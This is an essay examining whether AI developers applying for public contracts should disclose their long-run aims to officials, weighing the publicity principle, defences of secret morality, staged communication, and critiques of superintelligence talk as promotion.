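One of his examples is a state that promises aid to an ally but reserves the right to break the promise whenever its survival is at stake. If it announced this policy, nobody would form an alliance with it. A developer might similarly have a policy of describing its agents as a sorting tool until officials depend on them, and then extending them. That policy would defeat itself if the developer stated it on the application.

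In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls applied publicity to the principles of a whole society. He imagined people choosing those principles without knowing what position they would hold, and he required them to choose principles that everyone could know about. The reason is close to the one about consent, since people cannot agree to terms hidden from them. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) traces the requirement from Rawls back through Kurt Baier to Kant, and describes it as requiring moral rules to be suitable for public acknowledgement and acceptance. Many published procurement codes let applicants keep trade secrets, but it is hard to imagine one that lets them leave out any plan officials would probably reject.

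That contrast exposes a weakness in Kant's test, because the result depends on how generally the policy is stated. In the Stanford entry's example, police planning a raid on the mafia cannot announce the date, but they can openly defend a policy of surprise raids, and nobody thinks the secrecy makes the raid unjust. Another of its examples is closer to AI. Suppose courts aimed at social peace but let people believe they aimed at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they think them just. Announcing this would defeat the courts' purpose, but they could announce a vaguer policy of sometimes pursuing one legitimate goal under the name of another without defeating it. A company could likewise describe almost any decision not to disclose its goals in terms general enough to pass the test.

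The legal philosopher David Luban, whose work the entry discusses, suggests a remedy, which is to treat a policy's failure when made public as a sign of injustice only if whatever makes it fail rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. A developer does nothing unjust by keeping quiet when disclosure would hurt it by letting a rival copy its product. But if disclosure would hurt the developer because residents do not want machines deciding who gets housing, their objection is legitimate, and a plan that works only by avoiding it wrongs them.

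Even with this remedy, a policy can pass the test and still be unjust. Kant himself observed that anyone with far superior power doesn't need to hide their plans. If an agency can no longer do without a supplier, for example, the supplier could announce that it plans to take over the agency's decisions and then go ahead with the plan.

### The defence of secret morality

Some philosophers deny that secrecy is a sign of wrongdoing. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that right actions are those with the best consequences, and noticed that some actions have good consequences only if few people hear about them. For example, breaking a useful rule may do good once, but news of the breach weakens everyone's respect for the rule. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints the passage in which he concluded that it may be right "to do and privately recommend"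 what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He added that this opinion should be kept comparatively secret.

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He had in mind officials who teach simple rules to the people they govern but exempt themselves for the general good. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, traces the problem to the gap between the impartial standpoint utilitarians use to justify morality and the attitudes people need to live by it.

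In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick and accepted that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, must sometimes approve of acts that are right only in secret. The paper's Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), discusses several cases. In one, a general quietly spares a deserter life imprisonment because the man has two small children, knowing that the army would fight less well if soldiers heard of it. In another, campaigners against poverty believe that comfortable people should give far more than 10% of their income, but publicly ask people for 10% because a higher demand would put most of them off and raise less money.

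In an interview reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agreed that the colonial attitude Williams described is objectionable, but said secret morality need not involve it. He also said that if someone challenged the 10% figure, he would admit that it was a guideline chosen for general acceptance and that the person should give more if willing. This is fairly mild secrecy, since it ends as soon as somebody asks. By the same standard, a developer would have to answer truthfully if an official asked about its aims, but the official would first have to suspect there was something to ask about.

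Williams's attack is less decisive than it looks. *Secret Government* (2021) finds no successful argument in his work for a complete ban on officials giving false reasons for their policies. Calling a practice colonial or elitist does not show that it could never produce the best outcome.

In the defenders' cases, however, the person keeping the secret gains nothing from it. The general takes a risk for someone else's children, and the campaigners who know the more demanding standard are supposed to give away more of their own money. But a developer that keeps quiet about its aims may win a contract worth millions, and it also decides whether its silence serves the public. One reader complained in a comment beneath the Singer interview that the discussion ignored how readily brilliant people persuade themselves that their selfish purposes serve the common good. Doctors in some places have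 to disclose their own interests in a treatment for much the same reason.

Secrecy also has to last, and companies are bad at keeping secrets. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that a surgeon could be right to kill one patient secretly and save four with the organs, but only in an imagined case where the secret is perfectly safe and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again. In the real world, they think it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it. A consequentialist can apply the same reasoning to firms whose staff talk to journalists and whose old slides turn up in court. Singer could not think of an example on the spot when the interviewer, Joe Walker, asked him for a noble lie that had worked. Walker had pointed out that successful ones may stay hidden, so Singer's answer proves little, but it also gives companies no reason to expect such a lie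 to work.

Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, makes an objection that would hold even against someone who gains nothing from keeping the secret. He concedes that consequentialists can answer most of the familiar complaints, such as that secret moralities are incoherent or unfair. His own objection is about how benefits and burdens are justified. Whether a burden is acceptable depends heavily on the point of view of the person who carries it, so nobody can justify it to her while hiding the reason for it. For example, a claimant who loses the right to have a person hear her appeal may have a good reason to accept the change, but she can't judge that reason unless she is told it. The objection is strongest when the party that hides the reason also benefits.

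Cholbi separates secret moralities from indirect ones, in which people follow simple rules to save time and are free to learn the reasons behind them. Similarly, a developer may leave out a great deal to keep its application readable. That differs from leaving out a plan because the application would fail if the official knew of it. Sidgwick's defence of secrecy covers rare acts by people who have nothing to gain and good reason to expect that the secret will hold. Applicants for public contracts seldom meet either condition, so the publicity principle, with Luban's restriction, is the better guide for them.

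### Candour inside AI safety

Some AI safety campaigners have demanded similar openness from their own colleagues. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, had met researchers, investors and politicians who privately wanted progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop but publicly supported milder measures to be taken seriously. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they called it lying to hide one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the motive. They particularly objected to colleagues who loudly endorsed responsible scaling policies, which tie companies' further development to safety conditions, while privately thinking that all such development should stop.

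A commenter replied that most people would not call this lying, and that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15, as long as they do not misrepresent their preference. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to developers. A company may apply for permission to sort claims without asking for everything it eventually wants, but it should not let officials believe that it wants nothing more.

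A follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, reports another reply, that leaving something out cannot already be a lie because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. This is a good point about the word "lie", but the oath also shows that courts ask more of witnesses than people ask of each other in conversation. They do so because somebody will rely on the testimony to make a decision, just as officials rely on applications.

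In 2024, MIRI said it was being blunt because many other groups already offered a watered-down message, audiences recognise political manoeuvring, and only the full message would move governments to take measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. That message covers the risk of human extinction and a policy for preventing it. MIRI's hope that humanity will one day build smarter-than-human systems safely appears only in a footnote. A legislator persuaded by the main message could easily conclude that MIRI opposes such systems for ever. Anyone who expects developers to disclose their long-run aims to officials should expect the same of MIRI, even though MIRI is asking for a halt rather than permission to build anything.

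MIRI's president, Nate Soares, returned to the theme in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). His evidence was the response to a forthcoming book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI's threat to human survival. They approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety reports that the governor vetoed. He thought it failed partly because it was not explicit that AI could kill everyone, while a friend who had helped to draft it thought a milder bill might have passed. Soares admits that the bill's failure is consistent with both views. The friend was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even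 though it worked in 2025.

Leahy, Alfour and Soares write about danger, as does MIRI except in its footnote, and none of them argues that AI developers must disclose the futures they hope for. Their principle might cover those hopes, since Leahy and Alfour want people to state their true beliefs about "grave matters", and who will govern is surely one. Their evidence applies less easily. Someone who warns an official about extinction is describing an outcome she also wants to avoid, but someone who tells her they hope AI will take over her department may be announcing a conflict with her. Praise for a frightening book is therefore weak evidence of how she would respond to that hope.

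In another respect, the case for disclosing goals is stronger than the case for disclosing risks. Officials can ask independent scientists how dangerous AI is, but no outside expert can tell them what a particular company has decided to work towards.

### The charge of tyranny

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the case much more angrily in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026). Company leaders predict that superintelligence will change every part of life and might kill everyone, and they are building it without having asked the people it will affect. They promise that democracy will flourish afterwards, but Torres calls this "a form of tyranny".

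The argument relies only on what the leaders have said in public and on nobody being able to opt out of the results. Torres imagines a fertiliser company whose chief executive announces that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would step in whether the chief executive was greedy, idealistic or careless. The comparison fits building superintelligence better than selling a claims system, because nobody expects a claims system to cause a comparable disaster. The objection applies to the claims system only if selling it helps to build or entrench the more dangerous technology. It might, by bringing in revenue, data or political support, but that needs evidence in each case.

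Torres also makes claims about motives, which the consent argument does not depend on. According to Torres, Altman and Amodei apparently believe that only superintelligence will let them upload their minds and colonise the universe, and they therefore do not care what the public wants. Torres cites Altman's arrangement with Nectome, a company that aims to preserve brains, and a passage by Amodei about transcending physical limits. But being interested in uploading is very different from running a company to achieve it. Both men say they support democratic control of AI, and Torres's evidence does not settle whether they mean it.

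Torres also says that Altman was "outright lying" in 2016 when he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. No such board exists, but Altman lied only if there was no such plan when he spoke, and Torres does not show that. Whether or not he lied, the episode gives officials a reason to get any promise of public control written into the contract.

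Torres is confident that the public would vote to end the enterprise, and cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. People can worry about a technology and still want to keep it, so we can't infer from the survey how they would vote. But Torres's argument doesn't depend on this prediction, because if people are entitled to be asked, that entitlement holds even if they would say yes.

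Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, reaches a milder conclusion without discussing anyone's motives. She argues that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies deserve a say in where those institutions use AI, and that residents deserve a say over proposed data centres. She recalls choosing which stories to read online without knowing why those stories appeared. Residents who may vote only on a data centre's water use and noise are likewise free to choose, but only among options that someone else selected for reasons they have not heard.

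### Publishing is not informing

Developers can reply that Altman and Amodei have published their expectations at length and anyone can read them. This is a good answer to a charge of secrecy. A company that describes its hopes on its own website and still wins contracts has gone some way towards passing Kant's test.

Publishing an essay on a website is a poor answer to the argument from consent, which depends on what the official understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, drawing on Luban, distinguishes several degrees of publicity. At the lowest, each person knows something or can find it out. With mutual knowledge, each person also knows that the others know. At the highest, people actively debate it. Such an essay guarantees only that people can find out, which can amount to very little. The entry notes that in many countries citizens make surprisingly little use of freedom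 of information laws, whose existence remains rather obscure.

Mutual knowledge matters because it makes a developer's plans harder to ignore. An official who has read Amodei's essay privately can leave it out of the hearing, and residents won't know whether the committee considered it. If the developer describes its plans in the application, everyone at the hearing knows that everyone else has had the chance to read about them, and the committee will find it awkward to say nothing about them.

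The essays also do not address the specific decision an official has to make. *The Silent Consensus* and *Handing over humanity* show that people in the industry disagree about whether machines should govern, but an official could not learn from either whether her supplier intends to remove the caseworker's sign-off in the second year.

A duty to inform can reasonably require the developer to state in the application, in language the official can use, its adopted plans for the product and any larger aim those plans serve. A page would usually be enough for this. Attaching Amodei's two long essays would give the official far more to read and probably leave her knowing less, much as people learn little from the privacy terms they accept. The duty cannot extend to guaranteeing that she understands, because no developer can make anyone read. Officials can also fairly be expected to do their own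 research, as the senators who questioned Altman in 2023 did when they found his old blog post.

A developer whose leaders have already publicly described their aims also cannot call those aims confidential when a state asks for them in writing. It can still argue that the aims are too distant or uncertain to affect a contract for sorting claims.

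## The case for staged communication

Supporters of staged communication think that an official decides best when she hears about things she can check and act on, and that long-run aims are too distant and uncertain for this. She can measure whether the benefits agents sort claims correctly, for example, and write a contract term about it. She can't check a prediction that AI will one day run governments, and the developer may think differently in two years. If she hears the prediction too early, she may stop listening to the developer or support a hasty law. Supporters therefore think the developer should discuss sorting now, ending the caseworker's sign-off once the pilot has produced error rates, and drafting the department's budget once it has a system that might be able to do so.

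Staged communication requires that the public eventually hear everything, unlike Sidgwick's defence of secret morality. But both let the better-informed side judge what other people are ready to hear, so developers need good reasons for waiting.

### Amodei's four reasons

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of powerful AI. He wanted to focus where effort would make the most difference, and market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could still greatly change the risks. He did not want to look like a propagandist distracting people from the dangers. He disliked the grandiosity of company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. And he wanted to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, because talk of uploaded minds and space exploration puts most people off and brings in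 unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

These are good reasons for a company not to advertise, but weaker reasons for keeping a disputed goal from an official. Market forces will not settle whether machines should decide who gets housing, so the leverage argument favours raising the subject while the official's choices still count. A company that tells a department it plans to take over the department's decisions is unlikely to sound like a propagandist to the department. As for grandiosity, a company still has a grand ambition after it stops talking about it, and officials can't restrain an ambition they have never heard of.

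The worry about science fiction is better supported. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes a public dispute among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s. It peaked in 2003, when Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued over whether tiny machines could ever build things molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas think the debate left people with a caricature of the field and lost researchers a chance to interest politicians in developing it responsibly.

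Stix and Maas also describe a case with the opposite outcome. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to set standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They openly discussed the risk of new diseases, though it was hypothetical, and this is said to have helped policymakers have a well-grounded debate. Stix and Maas cite a retrospective by Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the meeting, so it is not a neutral assessment. Still, the biologists proposed standards, which gave officials a way to act on a distant possibility. A developer could do the same by attaching a contract term to each long-run aim it mentions.

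A developer also can't always blame tone when people dislike its long-run goals. A resident who finds the idea of rule by machines off-putting may understand it perfectly well. If her objection is legitimate, a developer who avoids it wrongs her under Luban's version of the publicity principle.

Amodei set aside his own reasons in the same 2024 essay because he thought people need hope as well as fear. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had "written often" about the benefits. The 2024 essay also shows how to postpone a subject honestly. Amodei told readers he was intentionally leaving out mind uploading, which he thought almost certainly possible in principle but expected to fall outside the five to ten years he was discussing. This disclosure took two sentences, and it gave readers who care about uploading enough information to question him further.

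### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes the best-known argument for proceeding in steps. OpenAI argued that releasing successively more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to understand them, experience their benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy, pass regulations and "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". It added that planning without experience is hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Slides on the US Department of Energy's website (2023) repeat the passage on gradual transition word for word.

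This argument is about when to release products, but it could plausibly extend to what developers say. A caseworker who has used an agent for a year can understand a claim about a more capable one better than a caseworker who has never seen one. OpenAI's 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* comes close to extending the argument this way when it describes moving forward in increments "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states".

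But a company can evidently release its systems in stages and still say early on where it thinks they lead, as OpenAI did. In its 2023 post, OpenAI warned that a misaligned superintelligence could cause "grievous harm to the world". In its 2025 post, it predicted that the world after artificial general intelligence would probably be more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s.

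People also learn about the product from gradual experience, but not about the supplier's intentions. After the agents have sorted claims for a year, the official knows how often they make mistakes, but she can't infer from their error rate whether the developer plans to end the sign-off.

AI development may also outpace evaluation. Suppose a department needs eighteen months to evaluate a pilot, and the developer replaces its agents with much more capable ones every six months. When the evaluation appears, the department is using a system three generations newer than the one it studied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that "everything is happening faster", and proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people. If he is right about the pace, officials can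 no longer count on learning from one stage before the next arrives, and they need to hear about later stages sooner than they did in 2023.

Companies can also revise their accounts of how gradual they were. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it at first released only a smaller version. In its 2025 post, OpenAI attributed that caution to an outdated belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post, but Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". According to The Decoder, he argued that the staggered release was already an example of learning step by step. The disagreement would be easier to settle if OpenAI had published in 2019 what it was waiting to learn before releasing the full model and what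 would show that it had learned it.

### Limited credibility

Advocates of unusual causes have a different reason for holding back. *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, a 2014 post that circulated in the effective altruism movement, treats a person's credibility as a budget. It argues that people are slow to accept strange-sounding ideas, even when the evidence is overwhelming, and that one strange belief makes a person's other beliefs seem strange too. It therefore advises advocates to choose a few unusual positions and be conventional about everything else. Social psychologists had already described a similar idea, called "idiosyncrasy credits".

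The post describes its evidence as "not great" and calls for more research, but many people will recognise the experience it reports. A safety researcher who wants a state to test its benefits agents may get a better hearing if she does not begin by predicting that digital minds will outnumber humans.

*Socially optimal weirdness* objects that if everybody followed this advice, thinking hard about one subject and taking the most common position on all the others, people would settle almost every question by conforming. Nearly everyone in public life has a more urgent use for their credibility than the distant future of AI, so the subject could go undiscussed for decades even if most people privately thought it important.

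The budget for unusual views is also less fixed than the metaphor suggests. An unusual view can attract some people and repel others, and it becomes less unusual as more people express it. In 2014 a politician who warned about superintelligence would have sounded eccentric, but by 2026 Altman was discussing the loss of human control at the Security Council. Experiments can test whether candour about distant aims still makes a speaker less credible, but the post was written without them.

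A more basic problem is that the advice was meant for advocates. A researcher who keeps quiet about digital minds is not hiding a plan to create them, and her silence does not win her a contract. A developer that keeps quiet about a plan it has adopted for the department is protecting credibility it might deserve to lose. It may also lose more credibility later, as the organisers of a cloud-brightening trial in Alameda, California, did when the city stopped the trial in 2024.

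### Races and early rules

Some people fear that talking vividly about superintelligence helps bring it about. If a laboratory says it expects to build superintelligence within two years, rivals may hurry and governments may feel they have to join in. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a company's public actions can have this effect when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible costs of deploying its systems. It said it would significantly change its plans if such costs came to outweigh the benefits.

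Forecasts shared in private can also start races. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a message Altman sent to Musk in May 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The people best placed to join a race already had the forecast. Keeping it from benefits officials or town councils would have left them less prepared without slowing anyone down.

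A related fear is that early publicity leads to early rules that are hard to undo. Digital minds are the best example, because legislators have started to act even though scientists don't know whether AI systems could be conscious. Bills in several US states would deny AI systems rights and legal personhood, and some would declare that AI cannot be conscious.

In interviews between February and April 2026, 29 philosophers, lawyers, scientists and others who work on these questions generally preferred building institutions quietly to loud public messaging. Almost all opposed legislating now. They worried about raising false alarms, provoking a backlash and fixing a framework in law before anyone understood the subject. All 27 who discussed the state bills had concerns about them, though many doubted the bills would matter much. Most of the 29 came from a small field with close links to AI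 safety research in Britain and the United States, so their agreement is weak evidence of what experts elsewhere think. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* similarly warns that a bad start could bring the whole effort to "a premature end".

The bills are also a reason not to wait. Legislators wrote them while most of the experts favoured caution, so when experts hold back, people who know less can end up writing the laws. And commercial decisions can be as hard to reverse as laws. If a company built products that ran millions of possibly conscious systems, and hospitals and schools came to rely on them, a legislature that had waited for the science would have far fewer options.

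These experts advised against public campaigns and premature laws. A developer can follow that advice and still tell a regulator, in a few sentences, that it thinks its future systems might have moral status and that it has not decided what it would do in that case.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on ends

Staged communication is easier to defend because people can often make good decisions about AI without settling where it should lead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people who disagree about deep principles still agree on a particular decision. Stix and Maas say that such agreements suit cases where the disagreement looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. They give the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters could agree on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have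 them.

Stix and Maas wanted scholars who worry about AI's present harms to cooperate in this way with scholars who worry about its distant ones. Both groups can support rules against AI-generated disinformation, for example, the first because it damages today's elections and the second because a society that can't tell what is true will handle powerful AI badly. Policymakers then get one proposal from two groups that might otherwise have competed for their attention. The rule also lasts longer, because writing it doesn't require predicting how capable AI will become.

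The benefits office and the developer could reach a similar agreement. Two officials and the developer could all sign a contract that requires a caseworker to approve every decision, even though their reasons differ. One official wants the requirement because the agents make mistakes. Her colleague wants it because he thinks only a person should exercise the state's power over another person. The developer accepts it because customers expect it, and hopes to remove it later.

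Suppose that at signing the agents get 8 claims in 100 wrong and the caseworkers get 5 wrong. Two years later the agents get 2 wrong. The first official no longer has a reason to keep the sign-off, and the developer asks to remove it. Her colleague objects as strongly as before. The disagreement about ends returns once the agents make fewer errors than the caseworkers, and by then the office has fewer caseworkers to fall back on.

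Stix and Maas foresaw this, warning that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out when they stop holding. They saw these agreements as a stopgap, and thought that a hasty one could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also feared that people would agree only on vague principles. "Humans must stay in control" could be one. Altman and Amodei both endorsed something like it in November 2026, but a benefits office can't use it to decide whether to keep its sign-off.

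People can also set a disagreement aside only if they know they have it, which scholars arguing in public can take for granted. The two officials can learn each other's reasons by talking over lunch, but neither can set aside the developer's hope of removing the sign-off if the developer has never mentioned it. An incompletely theorized agreement therefore lets the parties postpone an argument about long-run aims, but it does not excuse a developer for hiding the disagreement.

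### The 2016 emails

OpenAI's founders privately planned a staged change of policy within weeks of announcing the organisation in December 2015. Internal Tech Emails reproduces a thread of 2 January 2016 about Scott Alexander's article "Should AI be open?". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered that AI might improve very suddenly and that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough computers. He wrote, "As we get closer to building AI, it will make sense to start being ..."

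He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he said sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes" (quoted in VentureBeat). Musk replied, "Yup."

The public learned of this in pieces. OpenAI wrote in its charter, published in April 2018, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019, it withheld the full GPT-2 model and explained why. OpenAI (2024) published the email on 5 March 2024 to answer a lawsuit by Musk. In the main text of that post, it ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment. By then, Fortune (2024) reported, Musk was complaining that the company had effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. More emails were released later that year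 through the court case and a second OpenAI post.

The public learned of OpenAI's plan to become less open after about two years. It learned after eight that the early openness was partly meant to help with recruitment, because two of the people who knew this had fallen out. The safety reason for becoming less open and the recruitment reason for starting out open deserve separate judgements. OpenAI could have announced the safety reason on its first day without weakening it, since a rule against publishing dangerous work doesn't depend on secrecy. The recruitment reason is harder to announce. A researcher who hears that the laboratory shares everything for now, partly because this helps it hire people like her, may reasonably ask whether the sharing will stop after she joins.

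The email does not show that OpenAI told any recruit something false. Some recruits may have guessed that the openness would not last, and anyone who disliked the change could leave. But a researcher who turned down another job in 2016 because of OpenAI's openness did so without knowing a fact that its founders had discussed in writing.

### Four tests

Staging and concealment can look the same from outside, because in both cases the developer says nothing yet. Four tests tell them apart:

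- **The schedule is public.** Anyone can find out that the developer is leaving a subject for later, and roughly what the subject is.
- **The developer fixes in advance what will make it say more.** The trigger is an event that outsiders can recognise, such as the agents making fewer errors than caseworkers.
- **Direct questions get true answers.** An official who asks about a later stage hears what the developer currently plans, including that it has not decided.
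- **Nothing irreversible comes before the relevant disclosure.** The department hears about the plan to end the sign-off while it still has enough caseworkers to refuse.

A developer that meets only some of these conditions can still mislead people. If its public schedule has no triggers, it can postpone the next announcement indefinitely. True answers help only officials who know enough to ask, so the schedule has to be public. A developer could also keep to its schedule while the office loses its last experienced caseworker a month before the announcement.

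OpenAI's current plan is a good test case. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, named three main goals, one of which is to build an automated AI researcher. They reported the company's "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. They also expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, but said they did not want a future in which everything is automated.

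OpenAI does well on publicity. It has adopted the goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028 and published it on its own website about 21 months ahead. Few firms reveal as much about their research plans. The account is vague about what happens after that date. Altman and Pachocki write only that the automated researcher will help people to "collectively decide the path toward the future", and they don't explain how.

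The plan sets no triggers for further disclosure. "A significant fraction" could mean a fifth of the research or most of it, so outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had reached that point, and the company does not promise to announce it. In 2023 OpenAI called for "public consultation for major decisions" on artificial general intelligence, but it did not say which decisions were major. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's November proposal would require safeguards before each step up in capability. Those steps would also make good triggers for disclosure if a developer had to say at each one what it planned to do next.

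To see how OpenAI answers direct questions, which a published plan cannot show, an official could ask what share of the company's research is done by AI systems today, how the company measures that share, and who can overrule those systems.

Irreversibility is the most worrying of the four. OpenAI rightly announced its goal well before the target date. But AI will take over research one task at a time, and people may not notice when they pass the point where they could easily take the work back. The June plan doesn't commit OpenAI to identifying that point in advance or to telling anyone that it is close. A state that wanted such a warning would have to ask for it now and get the answer in writing.

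## Two arguments that disclosure would not settle the matter

Advocates of full disclosure and of staged communication both assume that an official decides better if she knows what the developer is working towards. Some critics think that telling her would worsen her decision, because talk of superintelligence helps sell the product and leaves her less time to consider harms she can already see. Others would tell her but think disclosure changes little, since she cannot accept a catastrophic risk on behalf of everyone who would bear it.

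### Long-run aims as promotion

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote in 2025 that artificial general intelligence had become "the argument to end all other arguments". A goal that large and vague outranks any competing concern. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that humans are not set up to coordinate on climate change. On that reasoning, the world should build more data centres, because advanced AI has the best chance of solving the problem. A resident who objects to a data centre's electricity use then seems to be opposing a solution to climate change.

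The promise also brings in money, because investors will pay for ever more chips if they think something far bigger is close. The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on that program, partly out of fear of Japan, and the program did not reach its goals. The institute thinks warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect as promises, since they also portray AI as immensely powerful and encourage a race with China.

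If this is right, a statement of long-run aims on an official form could work as an advertisement. A benefits official may forgive her claims software's errors more easily if she reads that it is a step towards AI that will run the whole state well. Amodei had a similar worry about sounding like a propagandist.

Part of the institute's case is weaker now that AI has advanced a great deal. That part relied on a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and it called existing models shallow. The point about promotion still holds, because a promise can silence a fair objection even if the promise later comes true.

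An official also learns very little from the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) show in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of it contains a choice about what is worth building. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. One rival test is whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, and another is whether it can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The AI Now Institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI using a figure of $100 billion in profits. A developer that writes "our goal is AGI" on its application could mean any of these, so officials should use the form to ask what the developer intends to do in their department.

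AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, objects to how people argue about the far future. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp describe three weaknesses in these arguments. The first is determinism. People start by guessing that superintelligence may arrive, then treat its arrival as fixed and ask only how to adapt. The second is false precision, which means treating experts' personal guesses like the odds of a coin toss. If people multiply a 1% guess by a vast number of future lives, the result outweighs any present harm. The third is an illusion of neutrality. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so focusing on it looks impartial, even though it neglects dignity and justice, which are harder to quantify.

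They add that distant risks are convenient for companies, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. But the risks are convenient only while governments do nothing about them. A government that took them seriously might limit or halt development, which would cost the companies a great deal.

Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and want institutions that can cope with whatever happens. A developer could meet most of their objections by stating its aims as decisions. For example, "We intend to end the caseworker's sign-off in the second year" contains no probability and does not suggest that anything is inevitable.

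The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for concentrating on the near term. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, as organisations learned to use them. Their claim is mainly about how slowly organisations change, so rapid progress in the models does not refute it. An official who agreed would ask about market and labour risks, including what the software will cost after the discount ends, what it would cost to move the department's records to a competitor, how many jobs will be lost, and who pays when an agent wrongly refuses a claim.

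These are good questions, and she can write the answers into a contract, but some of the answers depend on the developer's longer-term plans. Suppose sorting claims makes 40 of the department's 400 caseworkers unnecessary, and ending the sign-off would remove another 200. A forecast of 40 lost jobs would be accurate for the pilot but far too low for a five-year contract. A developer can't give an honest labour forecast while leaving out a plan it has already adopted.

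### Sincere belief and salesmanship

An official could safely ignore talk of superintelligence if company leaders used it only to raise money, but private remarks suggest that at least some people in the industry mean it. Altman's 2015 email to Musk predates OpenAI, and the AI builder who confided in Teslo was not trying to sell anything.

People can also believe in a product and promote it. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, who recalls remarks there such as "We need to sell the public on AGI". The reasoning was that people would otherwise be angry and would not let the company build it. This is one person's memory of unnamed colleagues, but if it is accurate, they expected to succeed and saw public acceptance as an obstacle to manage.

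Gary Marcus, who testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, argues in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that Altman turns to hype when he is in trouble. He notes that OpenAI published a report on superintelligence in April 2026, amid growing concern about its finances, but offers no proof that this concern prompted the report. Even if OpenAI's finances explain the timing, the company may believe what the report says.

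Sincerity matters to the official because people who believe in a goal tend to act on it. Asking for a company's aims in a formal application may also expose exaggeration. A chief executive risks very little by overstating the company's ambitions on a podcast, but a company that has to sign a statement of its adopted plans has a reason to leave out anything it does not intend.

### Three experiments on distraction

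The claim that distant dangers distract people from present ones is easier to test. It was prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial from that year, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how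 likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

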